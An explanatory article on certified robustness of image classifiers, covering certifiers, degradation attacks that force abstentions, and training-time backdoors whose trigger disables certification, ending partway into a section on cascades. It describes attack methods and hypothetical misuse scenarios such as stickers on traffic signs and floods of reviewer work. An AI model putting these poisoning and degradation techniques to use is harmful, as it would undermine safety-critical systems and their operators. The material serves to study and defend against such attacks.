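# Certified robustness of neural networks and how its guarantees fail in practice: forced rejections, cascades and distribution shift

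## What a robustness certificate promises and how it is computed

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, in most of this research an image, one label from a fixed list. In 2013 and 2014 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, showed separately that an attacker can change the label by changing the input very slightly, often by less than a person can see. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size seldom changes the label. The attacker has to find a harmful direction among very many, but the search takes little computation, because the attacker can use gradients, as in training, to work out how to change each pixel.

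The first defences against adversarial examples could be tested only by attacking them. The best known is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Stronger attacks broke many of these defences, and even when a network resists every known attack, an untried one might still succeed. Certified robustness aims to end this cycle by providing a certificate, which is a proof, or a statistical bound that holds with high confidence, that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. A certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet because it rules out adversarial examples within that distance, regardless of how an attacker searches for them.

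The property that a certificate establishes is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a perturbation budget ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

What a certificate covers depends on the norm used to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which an attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Rotating the image by a few degrees usually exceeds any such limit, and a certificate in these norms does not cover it.

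A certifier is a procedure that tries to produce a certificate. It takes a classifier, an input and ε, and returns either "robust" or "unknown". Many certifiers instead return a certified radius, the distance within which they guarantee a constant label at that input. A certifier is sound if the classifier is locally robust whenever the certifier returns "robust", and complete if it returns "unknown" only when an adversarial example exists. Unsoundness is by far the worse fault because it makes certificates false, whereas an incomplete certifier only returns "unknown" for some inputs at which the classifier is robust. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, also separates deterministic certifiers, which never certify an input that is not robust, from probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small probability that the user sets in advance, such as 0.1 per cent.

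Nearly all practical certifiers are incomplete because complete certification is computationally hard. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, it is NP-complete, and the known algorithms can need time that grows exponentially with the number of units. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time certifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

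Researchers compare models by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the certifier certifies at ε. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, which is usually infeasible to compute. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs whose label stays correct under a particular attack, is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. Some papers report the average certified radius, which is the mean over a test set with wrong predictions counted as zero.

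A certificate does not show that the predicted label is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks, stresses that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs. Anyone who relies on a certified classifier therefore has to ask whether the certificate is true, whether the prediction is right, and what the user loses if either is wrong or no certificate is issued.

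*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) groups certifiers into three families: relaxation-based methods, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing. It states that the last two achieve the best current results in the ℓ2 norm.

### Bound propagation and its relaxations

Bound propagation computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the certifier starts with a range for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes the smallest and largest value that each unit of the first layer can take. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, it turns a box with centre c and half-widths r into a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the range.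 It repeats this for each layer until it has a range for the score of each label. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no input in the starting box can change the prediction.

Interval arithmetic is sound and fast, but it loses a good deal of information about how units depend on each other. For example, if two hidden units both copy the same pixel, whose value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and one label's lead over another equals the first unit minus the second plus 0.1, then the lead is always exactly 0.1 and the label never changes. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary independently, so it gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3. Because that range includes negative values, the certifier has to return "unknown". In a deep network, these losses build up with every layer.

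Convex relaxations keep some of the dependence between units. Linear relaxations bound each unit's value above and below by linear functions of the input. The two copies of the pixel then cancel, and the certifier can issue the certificate. If a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, its graph has a kink in that range, so the certifier encloses the graph between straight lines, and the space between them loosens the bounds. Tighter enclosures take more computation. For a network of l layers with w units each, Li and colleagues put the computation on the order of lw² for interval bounds, lw³ for linear bounds and 2^(lw) for complete solvers.

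Interval propagation and convex relaxation usually produce bounds too wide to prove anything useful about a network trained without certification in mind. Developers therefore add a term to the training loss that rewards tight bounds. In *Position*, a critical paper on certified defences, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe interval propagation as more general and convex relaxation as typically tighter. They add that these methods restrict the choice of architecture and need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex models and high-dimensional data.

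### Lipschitz margins

The second family bounds the sensitivity of the network once, for all inputs, and has no need to trace a region around each of them. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. If the vector of scores is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, and the winning label leads its closest rival by a margin M, then the label cannot change within the radius

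M / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 appears because the worst perturbation lowers the top score and raises a competing one at the same time. When the vector of scores moves by a distance D, the difference between two of them can change by as much as √2 · D. Computing the certificate requires only one subtraction and one division beyond the ordinary run of the network.

Even a large margin gives no guarantee unless L is known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around a single image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For a classifier with L = 1, the margin declines slowly, and a margin of 0.34 is enough for the formula to certify a radius of about 0.24.

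A usable L is hard to obtain. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any vector. In an ordinary network the product is far too high, which makes the certified radii far too small. Designers therefore constrain the layers, usually to a constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices suit this purpose because they only rotate or reflect vectors, without stretching them. The constraint rules out some popular components, including attention, the core mechanism of transformers, which has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

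GloRo nets, short for globally robust, build the certifier into the classifier. Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson introduced them in 2021. As Brau and colleagues describe the design, it adds one more entry to the list of labels, written ⊥ and meaning "no answer", with the score

score of ⊥ = highest score among the labels that did not win + √2 · L · ε.

The score for ⊥ is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, the most by which an attacker with budget ε could reduce the leader's margin. If the winning label beats ⊥, its margin exceeds that amount, which is the condition for a certificate at ε. If ⊥ has the highest score, the network abstains. Training treats ⊥ as one more wrong answer, so the usual procedure increases the margins. The resulting global property, as Cullen and colleagues state it, is that for any two inputs within ε of each other, the network either gives both the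 same label or abstains on at least one. A band of abstention at least ε wide therefore separates any two regions with different labels.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the inside of the network. It starts from any classifier f and defines a new one, g. The label of g at x is the one that f returns most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value:

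g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Suppose that under this noise f returns the leading label with probability at least p_A, and each other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label of g is then constant within the ℓ2 radius

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

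The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f gives the leading label to at least a share p_A of the original cloud. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows that, of all the classifiers that fit this fact, the one that does worst on the shifted cloud divides the input space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that the shift carries as much of the cloud as possible across it. For that classifier, the probability of the leading label drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the formula above with p_B = 1 − p_A. Since f might be this worst classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

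Smoothing is related to the Lipschitz methods. Brau and colleagues point out that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probabilities gives 1/σ-Lipschitz functions of the input for any f, and that the radius of Cohen and colleagues is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant.

In practice, nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier has to estimate it. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the certifier first runs 100 noisy copies of the input through f to guess the leading label. It then runs 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often that label comes up. From the count it derives a lower bound on p_A that fails with probability at most 0.001. If the bound exceeds one half, the certifier uses one minus the bound for p_B and returns the radius. Otherwise it abstains. The certificate therefore holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

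Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Let α be the permitted failure probability and n the number of copies. Even if all n copies get the same label, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound on p_A is about 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations, so with σ = 0.25 the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.95. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every possible image the same label and whose true radius is infinite. Using ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 1.09. Raising σ is the effective way to reach larger radii, but f then has to recognise noisier images and makes more mistakes.

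This sampling takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes replacing most of it with a trained estimator, puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at over 1,500 GPU-hours. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for a certificate, but only 0.15 seconds to predict a label without a radius from 100 noisy copies.

### Individual and distributional guarantees

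Because certification can take this much computation, it matters whether a developer computes certificates once, before release, or for every input the system receives in use. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) distinguishes the guarantees these two practices provide. An individual guarantee is a certificate that the system computes in use for the specific input it receives. A distributional guarantee is a robustness score that the developer computes offline on a test set, and it holds in expectation for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test data.

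An individual guarantee has to be computed from the input x′, which the attacker may have altered, because the system never sees the original x. This is possible because distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved x by at most ε, then x lies within ε of x′, so a certificate at x′ covers x and the two must have the same label. The argument requires that another permitted change can undo the attacker's change. Fischer and colleagues studied rotations, which do not meet this condition. Software has to interpolate pixel values when it rotates an image, so rotating the image back does not restore the original. To give individual guarantees, they had to enclose every image from which the rotated one could have come. With the weaker distributional guarantee, they reached a provable robust accuracy of 73 per cent for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, on a restricted version of ImageNet.

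If the certifier is sound, an individual certificate holds wherever the input came from, whether it is a test photograph, a photograph taken in fog or pure static. A distributional score gives the proportion of inputs like those in the test set for which the network's prediction is both correct and stable, but it does not identify those inputs. It no longer applies under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the test data. The score also has sampling error. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so a score near 50 per cent is uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

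Only the distributional score reflects whether predictions are correct. Li and colleagues include the true label in their definition of verification, which is possible because test sets are labeled. A deployed system has no true labels to check its predictions against. Its user can therefore know that a particular prediction is stable, or that predictions of this general kind are mostly right and stable, but neither the certificate nor the score shows that the particular prediction is right.

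Systems also differ in what they do when certification fails. A GloRo net abstains, and operators can configure a smoothed classifier to do the same, so that people act only on labels that carry an individual guarantee. An attacker can then try to force abstentions. Other developers use certificates only for evaluation. They compare candidate models by certified robust accuracy, deploy the best one and let it answer every input without certifying individual answers.

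### What current models can certify

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent figures among deterministic methods. It scales a 1-Lipschitz network to as many as two billion parameters, chiefly by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replacing convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. In the paper's own comparison, the network beats earlier Lipschitz models on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much harder set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. All figures below are for the ℓ2 norm.

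| Data set | Budget ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 model was trained with extra images from a generative model. Without them, the best version reached a certified accuracy of 73.2 per cent at 36/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 85.0 per cent. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for each radius, and training for the larger one lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.0 to 41.0 per cent, as the last two rows show.

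These budgets are small. An attacker with 36/255 can change one pixel value by 36 brightness levels, or a thousand of them by about one level each. Even so, the gap between the two accuracy columns is wide. On CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget, 11 of every 100 images are classified correctly but get no certificate. On ImageNet at ε = 1, nearly half of the correct answers have no certificate, and a system that abstained without one would reject them all, even when nobody is attacking it.

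Smoothing had already exceeded 22.4 per cent at that radius in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent of their ImageNet sample at radius 1, with an ordinary accuracy of 57 per cent, and 49 per cent at radius 127/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 67 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the Lipschitz network, because its certificate is certain and takes a single run, whereas smoothing needs 100,000 runs to reach high confidence. But deterministic certification still means much lower accuracy on large images. Smoothing has also improved since 2019, largely through the addition of a denoiser, a network that cleans the noisy copies before the classifier receives them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claim a new state of the art for this approach on both data sets, in certified accuracy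 and in average certified radius.

An ℓ2 radius becomes much smaller when converted to the ℓ∞ norm, because a change of t in each of d pixel values has an ℓ2 length of t√d. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/388, about two thirds of a single brightness level.

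## Attacks that force a certified classifier to reject inputs

A certified system can check every input at run time and abstain whenever certification fails. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists this check as one meaning of "certified defence", alongside training networks to be certifiable and measuring certified accuracy on a test set. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Miné and colleagues (2020) use such a check to validate inputs.

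An attacker who cannot change a certified classifier's label may still be able to make its local robustness check fail, so that the system rejects an input it would have classified correctly. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this a degradation attack in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They claim that such attacks apply to every defence that checks local robustness, including those with a complete certifier.

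### A worked example on a line

Suppose inputs are points on a line, the decision boundary is at 0, every point to the right has the label "positive", and ε = 1. A clean input at 1.5 passes an exact check because all points from 0.5 to 2.5 are positive. The attacker subtracts 0.6, so the system receives 0.9. The prediction is still "positive", which is correct. But the check now has to cover the range from −0.1 to 1.9, which crosses the boundary, so it fails and the system abstains.

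The same attack works on every clean input between 1 and 2, because a shift of just under 1 leaves the input on the positive side but less than 1 from the boundary. An input beyond 2 stays more than 1 from the boundary whatever the attacker does. The table gives the outcome for clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

| Distance of clean input from the boundary | No check, under attack | Check, no attack | Check, under attack |
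|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Attacker can change the label | System abstains | Attacker can leave the system abstaining, but cannot get a wrong label past the check |
| Between 1 and 2 | Correct label | Correct label | Attacker can force the system to abstain |
| More than 2 | Correct label | Correct label | Correct label |

For inputs between 1 and 2 from the boundary, the check only does harm, because a classifier without it labels them correctly even under attack. The check helps only for inputs less than 1 from the boundary, where it turns possible wrong answers into abstentions.

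Whether the abstention at 0.9 is needless depends on where genuine inputs lie. If some lie at −0.1, an attacker could have moved one across the boundary to 0.9, so abstaining is justified. If no genuine input lies within 1 of the boundary, anything that arrives at 0.9 must have started on the positive side. Leino and colleagues call the checks over-cautious in the second case. The received input has the same label as all valid inputs within ε, but the check fails because the ball also contains points that are not valid inputs. A check restricted to valid inputs would avoid this mistake, but it would require an exact description of which arrays of pixel values are genuine photographs, which nobody has.

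### Why an input needs twice the radius to be safe

The one-dimensional pattern holds in any number of dimensions. An exact check passes an input if and only if the classifier f is locally robust there at ε. With such a check, a clean input x is safe from forced rejection by an attacker with budget ε if and only if f is locally robust at x for 2ε.

Suppose first that f gives one label throughout the ball of radius 2ε around x, and that the attacker submits some x′ within ε of x. Any point z that the check at x′ has to cover lies within ε of x′, so

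‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 2ε.

Every such z therefore has the same label as x, and the check passes.

Suppose that some z within 2ε of x has a different label. The attacker submits the midpoint, m = (x + z)/2. The ball of radius ε around m contains both x and z, so the check at m fails. If f is robust at x for budget ε, then m still has the label of x, and the system rejects a prediction that the attacker could not have changed.

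The argument works for any norm and any shape of boundary. It requires only that the midpoint be a possible input, which may mean rounding it for images stored in whole brightness levels. If the attacker's budget δ is smaller than the budget ε used in the check, a point nearer to x replaces the midpoint, and the required radius becomes ε + δ.

With an incomplete certifier, robustness at 2ε is still necessary, because a sound certifier rejects everything that an exact check rejects. It may not be sufficient, because the certifier's bounds can be too loose to certify x′. With interval bound propagation in the ℓ∞ norm, a *certificate* at x for 2ε guarantees a certificate for ε at every x′ within ε of x. This is because the box around x′ lies inside the larger box around x, and interval arithmetic never produces wider ranges from a smaller box. Linear relaxations may not give this guarantee,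 because many of them choose new bounding lines for each box.

### How fast a certified radius can fall

Lipschitz certificates also carry over from x to x′. When the input moves by a distance D, the margin M falls by at most √2 · L · D, so the radius M / (√2 · L) falls by at most D:

R(x′) ≥ R(x) − ‖x′ − x‖.

An image with a certified radius of at least 2ε therefore keeps a radius of at least ε after any change within the budget.

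Randomized smoothing satisfies the same inequality if the certifier is assumed to know the label probabilities exactly. A move of length D lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most D/σ each, so the radius falls by at most D. With two labels, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and the input passes a check at ε = 0.4. A change of length 0.3 can lower p_A to about 0.75 and the radius to 0.34. The base classifier still gives the correct label to about three in four noisy copies, but the input fails the check because its radius is now below ε. A real certifier estimates p_A from random samples, so its radius also varies slightly between runs, and an image close to the threshold can fail by chance.

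Published test scores therefore limit how much damage a degradation attack can do to these certifiers. Every test image that counts towards certified robust accuracy at 2ε remains correct and certified at ε under any permitted change. The attacker can at most take away the images that count at ε but not at 2ε:

loss of certified correct answers ≤ (certified robust accuracy at ε) − (certified robust accuracy at 2ε).

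On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has a certified robust accuracy of 81.7 per cent at 36/255 and 68.6 per cent at 72/255. If an operator rejected inputs with a certified radius below 36/255, an attacker with a budget of 36/255 could remove at most 13.1 percentage points, or about a sixth of the certified correct answers. The actual loss could be smaller, because an input's radius shrinks by the full distance the attacker moves it only where the network's output changes as fast as L allows. This calculation requires both scores to come from the same model, which LipNeXt's ImageNet scores do not.

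Leino and colleagues found in experiments that degradation attacks were effective against certified defences that were state of the art in 2022. Mangal makes a stronger claim in *Research Statement*, a summary of his own work, writing that adversaries can exploit run-time checks to "drastically reduce model utility". The LipNeXt figures suggest a milder effect for a current model at a small budget. "Drastically" is fair when many images have a certified radius between ε and 2ε, but certified accuracy at ε alone is not enough to tell how many do.

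### The cost of robustness at 2ε

One remedy based on this rule is to train the network for robustness at 2ε while leaving the run-time check at ε. Certified accuracy at 2ε is then the share of inputs on which the system stays correct and available under attack.

Raising the run-time check itself to 2ε would make things worse, because a stricter check gives the attacker more inputs that can be forced into rejection. If the LipNeXt operator checks at 72/255 while the attacker's budget remains 36/255, the share of correct and certified answers without an attack drops from 81.7 to 68.6 per cent. Under attack, the guaranteed share drops from 68.6 to 55.8 per cent, which is the certified accuracy at 108/255.

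Training for 2ε also requires the classes to be farther apart. If two genuine inputs with different true labels lie within 4ε of each other, their midpoint is within 2ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. A classifier can therefore be correct and robust at 2ε on every genuine input only if the classes are more than 4ε apart, twice the separation that robustness at ε requires. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory if differently labelled inputs are well enough separated, which they regard as a mild and realistic assumption. Doubling the required distance makes the assumption stronger, and current networks fall short of what the theory permits even at the smaller radius.

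How many certified predictions a network loses at a larger radius depends on the data and the training. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) reports the share of predictions certified, whether right or wrong, for small networks at several ℓ∞ budgets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share for networks trained for certification fell only from 97.3 per cent at ε = 0.02 to 95.7 per cent at 0.04. With ordinary training, it fell from 87.5 to 18.9 per cent. On German traffic signs, doubling the budget from 0.005 to 0.010 lowered the share from 83.2 to 73.4 per cent even with certified training. Because each figure comes from a separately trained network, the differences show how much the certified share drops at a larger radius, but they cannot be used in the bound on forced rejections.

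Another proposal is to improve the certifier. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (2022) recommends running approximate checkers together with an exact one. The cascade consists of checkers for a single classifier, not an ensemble of classifiers. An over-approximate checker can prove robustness with little computation, an under-approximate one can find a counterexample, and the exact checker decides the remaining cases. The paper argues that the exact check prevents unnecessary alarms, which matter in autonomous systems because switching to a fail-safe mode is highly undesirable. The exact check does prevent alarms caused by loose bounds, but it cannot stop degradation attacks, because the midpoint argument applies to exact checks too. The classifier is not locally robust at the midpoint, and the exact checker correctly reports that.

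### Triggers that disable certification

Degradation attacks work on an honestly trained network. Lorenz and colleagues studied an attacker who tampers with training to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour set off by a particular feature of the input, called the trigger. Most research on backdoors concerns triggers that produce a wrong label, but theirs make certification fail, so the system abstains.

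Lorenz and colleagues consider two levels of access. With direct access, the attacker trains the network and supplies it to the victim, as a subcontractor might. They consider this realistic because developers often prefer to sell a finished model and keep their data and methods private. With indirect access, the attacker can only add a few examples to the victim's training data, which is easy when the victim collects data from the web or from users. In either case, the attacker must also place the trigger in the inputs at run time. Earlier backdoor studies did this physically, with stickers on traffic signs and with special glasses.

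Before release, a developer who cares about certificates will measure accuracy and the share of inputs that can be certified. The attacker therefore tries to keep both high on inputs without the trigger and to lower the certified share only on inputs with it. The tampering trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on inputs with the trigger, which leaves too small a margin to certify them.

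Lorenz and colleagues tested four-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and small convolutional networks on a German benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The trigger was a small visible patch. They certified the networks with auto_LiRPA, a tool based on linear relaxations, using ℓ∞ budgets between 0.01 and 0.05 on MNIST and budgets of 0.005 and 0.010 on the traffic signs. In the attacks with indirect access, they added poisoned examples equal to 1 per cent of the training data. The table compares the certified share of marked images for clean and tampered networks.

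| Data and attack | ε | Clean network, marked images | Tampered network, unmarked images | Tampered network, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, attacker trains the network | 0.04 | 95.7% | 95.6% | 10.5% |
| Digits, attacker trains it and preserves accuracy on marked images | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| Digits, poisoned data, ordinary training | 0.02 | 88.3% | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Digits, poisoned data, adversarial training | 0.02 | 92.3% | 91.5% | 15.7% |
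| Digits, poisoned data, certified training | 0.02 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Digits, poisoned data, certified training | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, poisoned data, certified training | 0.005 | 83.0% | 82.2% | 40.8% |

The patch did not affect clean networks, so the drops come from the tampering. The drop in the first row is 85 percentage points. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed within about 0.2 points of the clean networks on digits and within about one point on traffic signs. The certified share of unmarked images fell by at most six points on digits and eight on traffic signs, with the largest losses under ordinary and adversarial training. A developer without a clean network for comparison would have little reason to suspect tampering.

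In the main comparison of the 2021 paper, poisoning alone lowered the certified share by at most 77 points. The abstract gives a figure of up to 95 points for 1 per cent of poisoned data, but in the detailed results that drop comes from the attacker who trains the network and preserves accuracy on marked images. In a separate experiment on an ordinarily trained digit network at ε = 0.02, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data lowered the certified share of marked images from 88.3 to 8.9 per cent, and poisoning 1 per cent lowered it to 3.5 per cent. The main comparison gives 15.6 per cent for the same 1 per cent of poisoned data, which suggests that the effect varies noticeably between training runs.

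*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), the published version of this work, reports that poisoning 1 per cent of the training data can make the model reject up to 100 per cent of inputs with the trigger. This figure includes inputs that would have been rejected without the attack. In the 2021 results, for example, no digits with the trigger were certified at ε = 0.04 for a poisoned network with ordinary training, but only 20.6 per cent were certified for its clean counterpart.

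In the row for certified training at ε = 0.05, the attack forces few rejections, and 93.6 per cent of marked images still receive a certificate. Most of those certificates must belong to wrong labels, because accuracy on marked images, averaged over the five networks trained this way, was 8.8 per cent, roughly what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Lorenz and colleagues treat this row as an exception and suggest that training for large margins leads the network to predict arbitrary labels with high robustness. The certificates are valid, but the user is worse off than with an abstention, because nothing prompts anyone to check the prediction.

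The attack also worked with a second certifier, DeepPoly, which gave almost the same certified shares. It had less effect on a larger network with six convolutional layers, where the certified share at ε = 0.005 was 20 per cent on unmarked images and 10 per cent on marked ones. At ε = 0.010 this network had no certified predictions even without tampering, so the attack could not reduce the share further. Lorenz and colleagues think similar backdoors would probably work against randomized smoothing, but they tested only certifiers that propagate bounds.

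They also tried three existing defences against backdoors:

- Fine-pruning removes units that stay inactive on trusted data and then retrains the network. With three quarters of the units in one layer gone, the certified share of marked digits rose from 15.6 to 38.0 per cent, against 90.8 per cent on unmarked digits.
- Neural Cleanse looks for one label that a small change can produce from almost any input. It detected nothing, because this backdoor does not favour any label.
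- Trojan network detection looks for unusually strong responses to reconstructed inputs. It also missed the backdoor, since the scores of all labels changed by similar amounts.

All three were built for triggers that cause misclassification, so their failure does not show that this kind of backdoor is undetectable. A developer who happened to test marked images would notice the collapse in certification at once, but the developer does not know what the mark looks like.

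### The load on the fallback

The consequences of an abstention depend on the procedure that takes over, which Lorenz and colleagues call the fallback. They divide fallbacks by what is lost. Some always produce an answer, but a worse one, for instance from a simpler and more robust model, hand-written rules, or a constant default. Others preserve the quality of the answer but take time or money, or provide no service at all. For example, a person or a slower certifier may examine the input, an authentication system may refuse access, or a vehicle may stop. An operator can also pass the input to another certified classifier, which creates other problems.

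With a for the share of inputs on which the system abstains, and u for average usefulness, such as accuracy, the usefulness of the whole system is

u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback.

The model always runs first, so the average cost c per input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

At ε = 0.03, a clean digit network leaves 3.5 per cent of marked images without a certificate, while the network whose attacker preserved accuracy on marked images leaves 92.2 per cent. If every input carries the mark and simple rules with 80 per cent accuracy classify the rejected images, the attack lowers overall accuracy from about 98 to about 81 per cent. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If people classify the rejected images instead, they have 26 times as many to examine, and the average time per image rises from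 36 to 923 times that of the network's prediction alone.

Lorenz and colleagues describe two systems in which this could matter. In the first, a supplier delivers a tampered traffic-sign recogniser to a car manufacturer, and an inconspicuous sticker on a sign then forces every passing car with that recogniser to hand control back to its driver. In the second, an app store scans submissions for malware with a model trained on public data and sends uncertified cases to human reviewers. An attacker who has poisoned the data could plant the trigger in a widely used software library, overwhelm the reviewers and delay releases across the store. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the supporting experiments used small image classifiers.

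They advise designing the fallback for the system's full load, because the abstention rate on clean test data is a poor guide to the rate under attack. They also call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Certified accuracy at 2ε already provides one for attackers who stay within ε, since the share of abstentions cannot exceed 100 per cent minus that accuracy. For LipNeXt with a check at 36/255, the limit is 31.4 per cent. No such bound covers the trigger, because the patch changes its pixels by far more than ε. A certificate at the unmarked image therefore does not extend to the marked one, however large a multiple of ε the developer trained for.

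### What each attacker needs, and what a system without abstention risks

A degradation attack requires no access to the training process and works against any network with a run-time check. However, the attacker has to compute a suitable change for each input and control the pixel values precisely enough to apply it, and the attack fails on inputs certified at 2ε. Tampering with the training is harder to arrange, but afterwards one mark works on nearly any input with no further computation, and the attacker can add it with a sticker or a few lines of code. Defending against degradation attacks requires larger margins, while preventing tampering requires control over who supplies the data and the model.

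Letting the system answer every input would prevent both attacks from forcing abstentions, but the user would lose the protection that abstention provides. Against a trigger, the outcome depends on how the attacker built the backdoor. Where Lorenz and colleagues preserved accuracy on marked images, a system without a check would still have labelled 98.6 per cent of them correctly, although the certificates failed, so a further small change might have flipped those labels. In their other experiments, accuracy on marked images fell below 50 per cent, and a system without a check would have returned the wrong labels without warning.

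LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 is again the example for an attacker who stays within ε. It misclassifies 7.3 per cent of clean images. The table shows the worst case consistent with its published scores for an attacker with a budget of 36/255.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers every input | 81.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| System abstains without a certificate at 36/255 | 68.6% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

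With the check in place, the share of wrong answers cannot exceed 7.3 per cent, the network's error rate on clean images, because a certificate at the received input also covers the clean one. The check prevents up to 11.0 wrong answers per hundred images but causes up to 24.1 abstentions. On these worst-case figures, it is worth having if an abstention does less than about 46 per cent as much harm as a wrong answer. That is easily true for a malware scanner with spare reviewers, but may be false for a car that has to stop on a motorway. Mangal and colleagues observed in 2023 that certified defences were not in wide use, so few operators have had to make this choice so far.

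## Why a cascade of certified classifiers is not itself certified

When a certified classifier has no certificate for an input, an operator can send the input to a second certified classifier instead of to a person, and to a third if the second has none either. This arrangement is called a cascade. It is a type of ensemble, or combination of classifiers, and each classifier in it is called a constituent. A cascade can give different labels to two inputs within ε of each other and issue a certificate for both, even though every certificate comes from a sound certifier.

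### Why researchers built cascades

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, turned to cascades because certified training left much of a large network's capacity unused. They trained their networks on bounds from a convex relaxation. A loss that rewards tight bounds also pushes weights towards zero, and many weights and whole filters became exactly zero.

To remedy this, they trained several networks in sequence. They trained the first on the whole training set, removed every example it could certify, trained the next on the rest, and so on. At test time they passed each image through the networks in the same order and kept the first certified answer.

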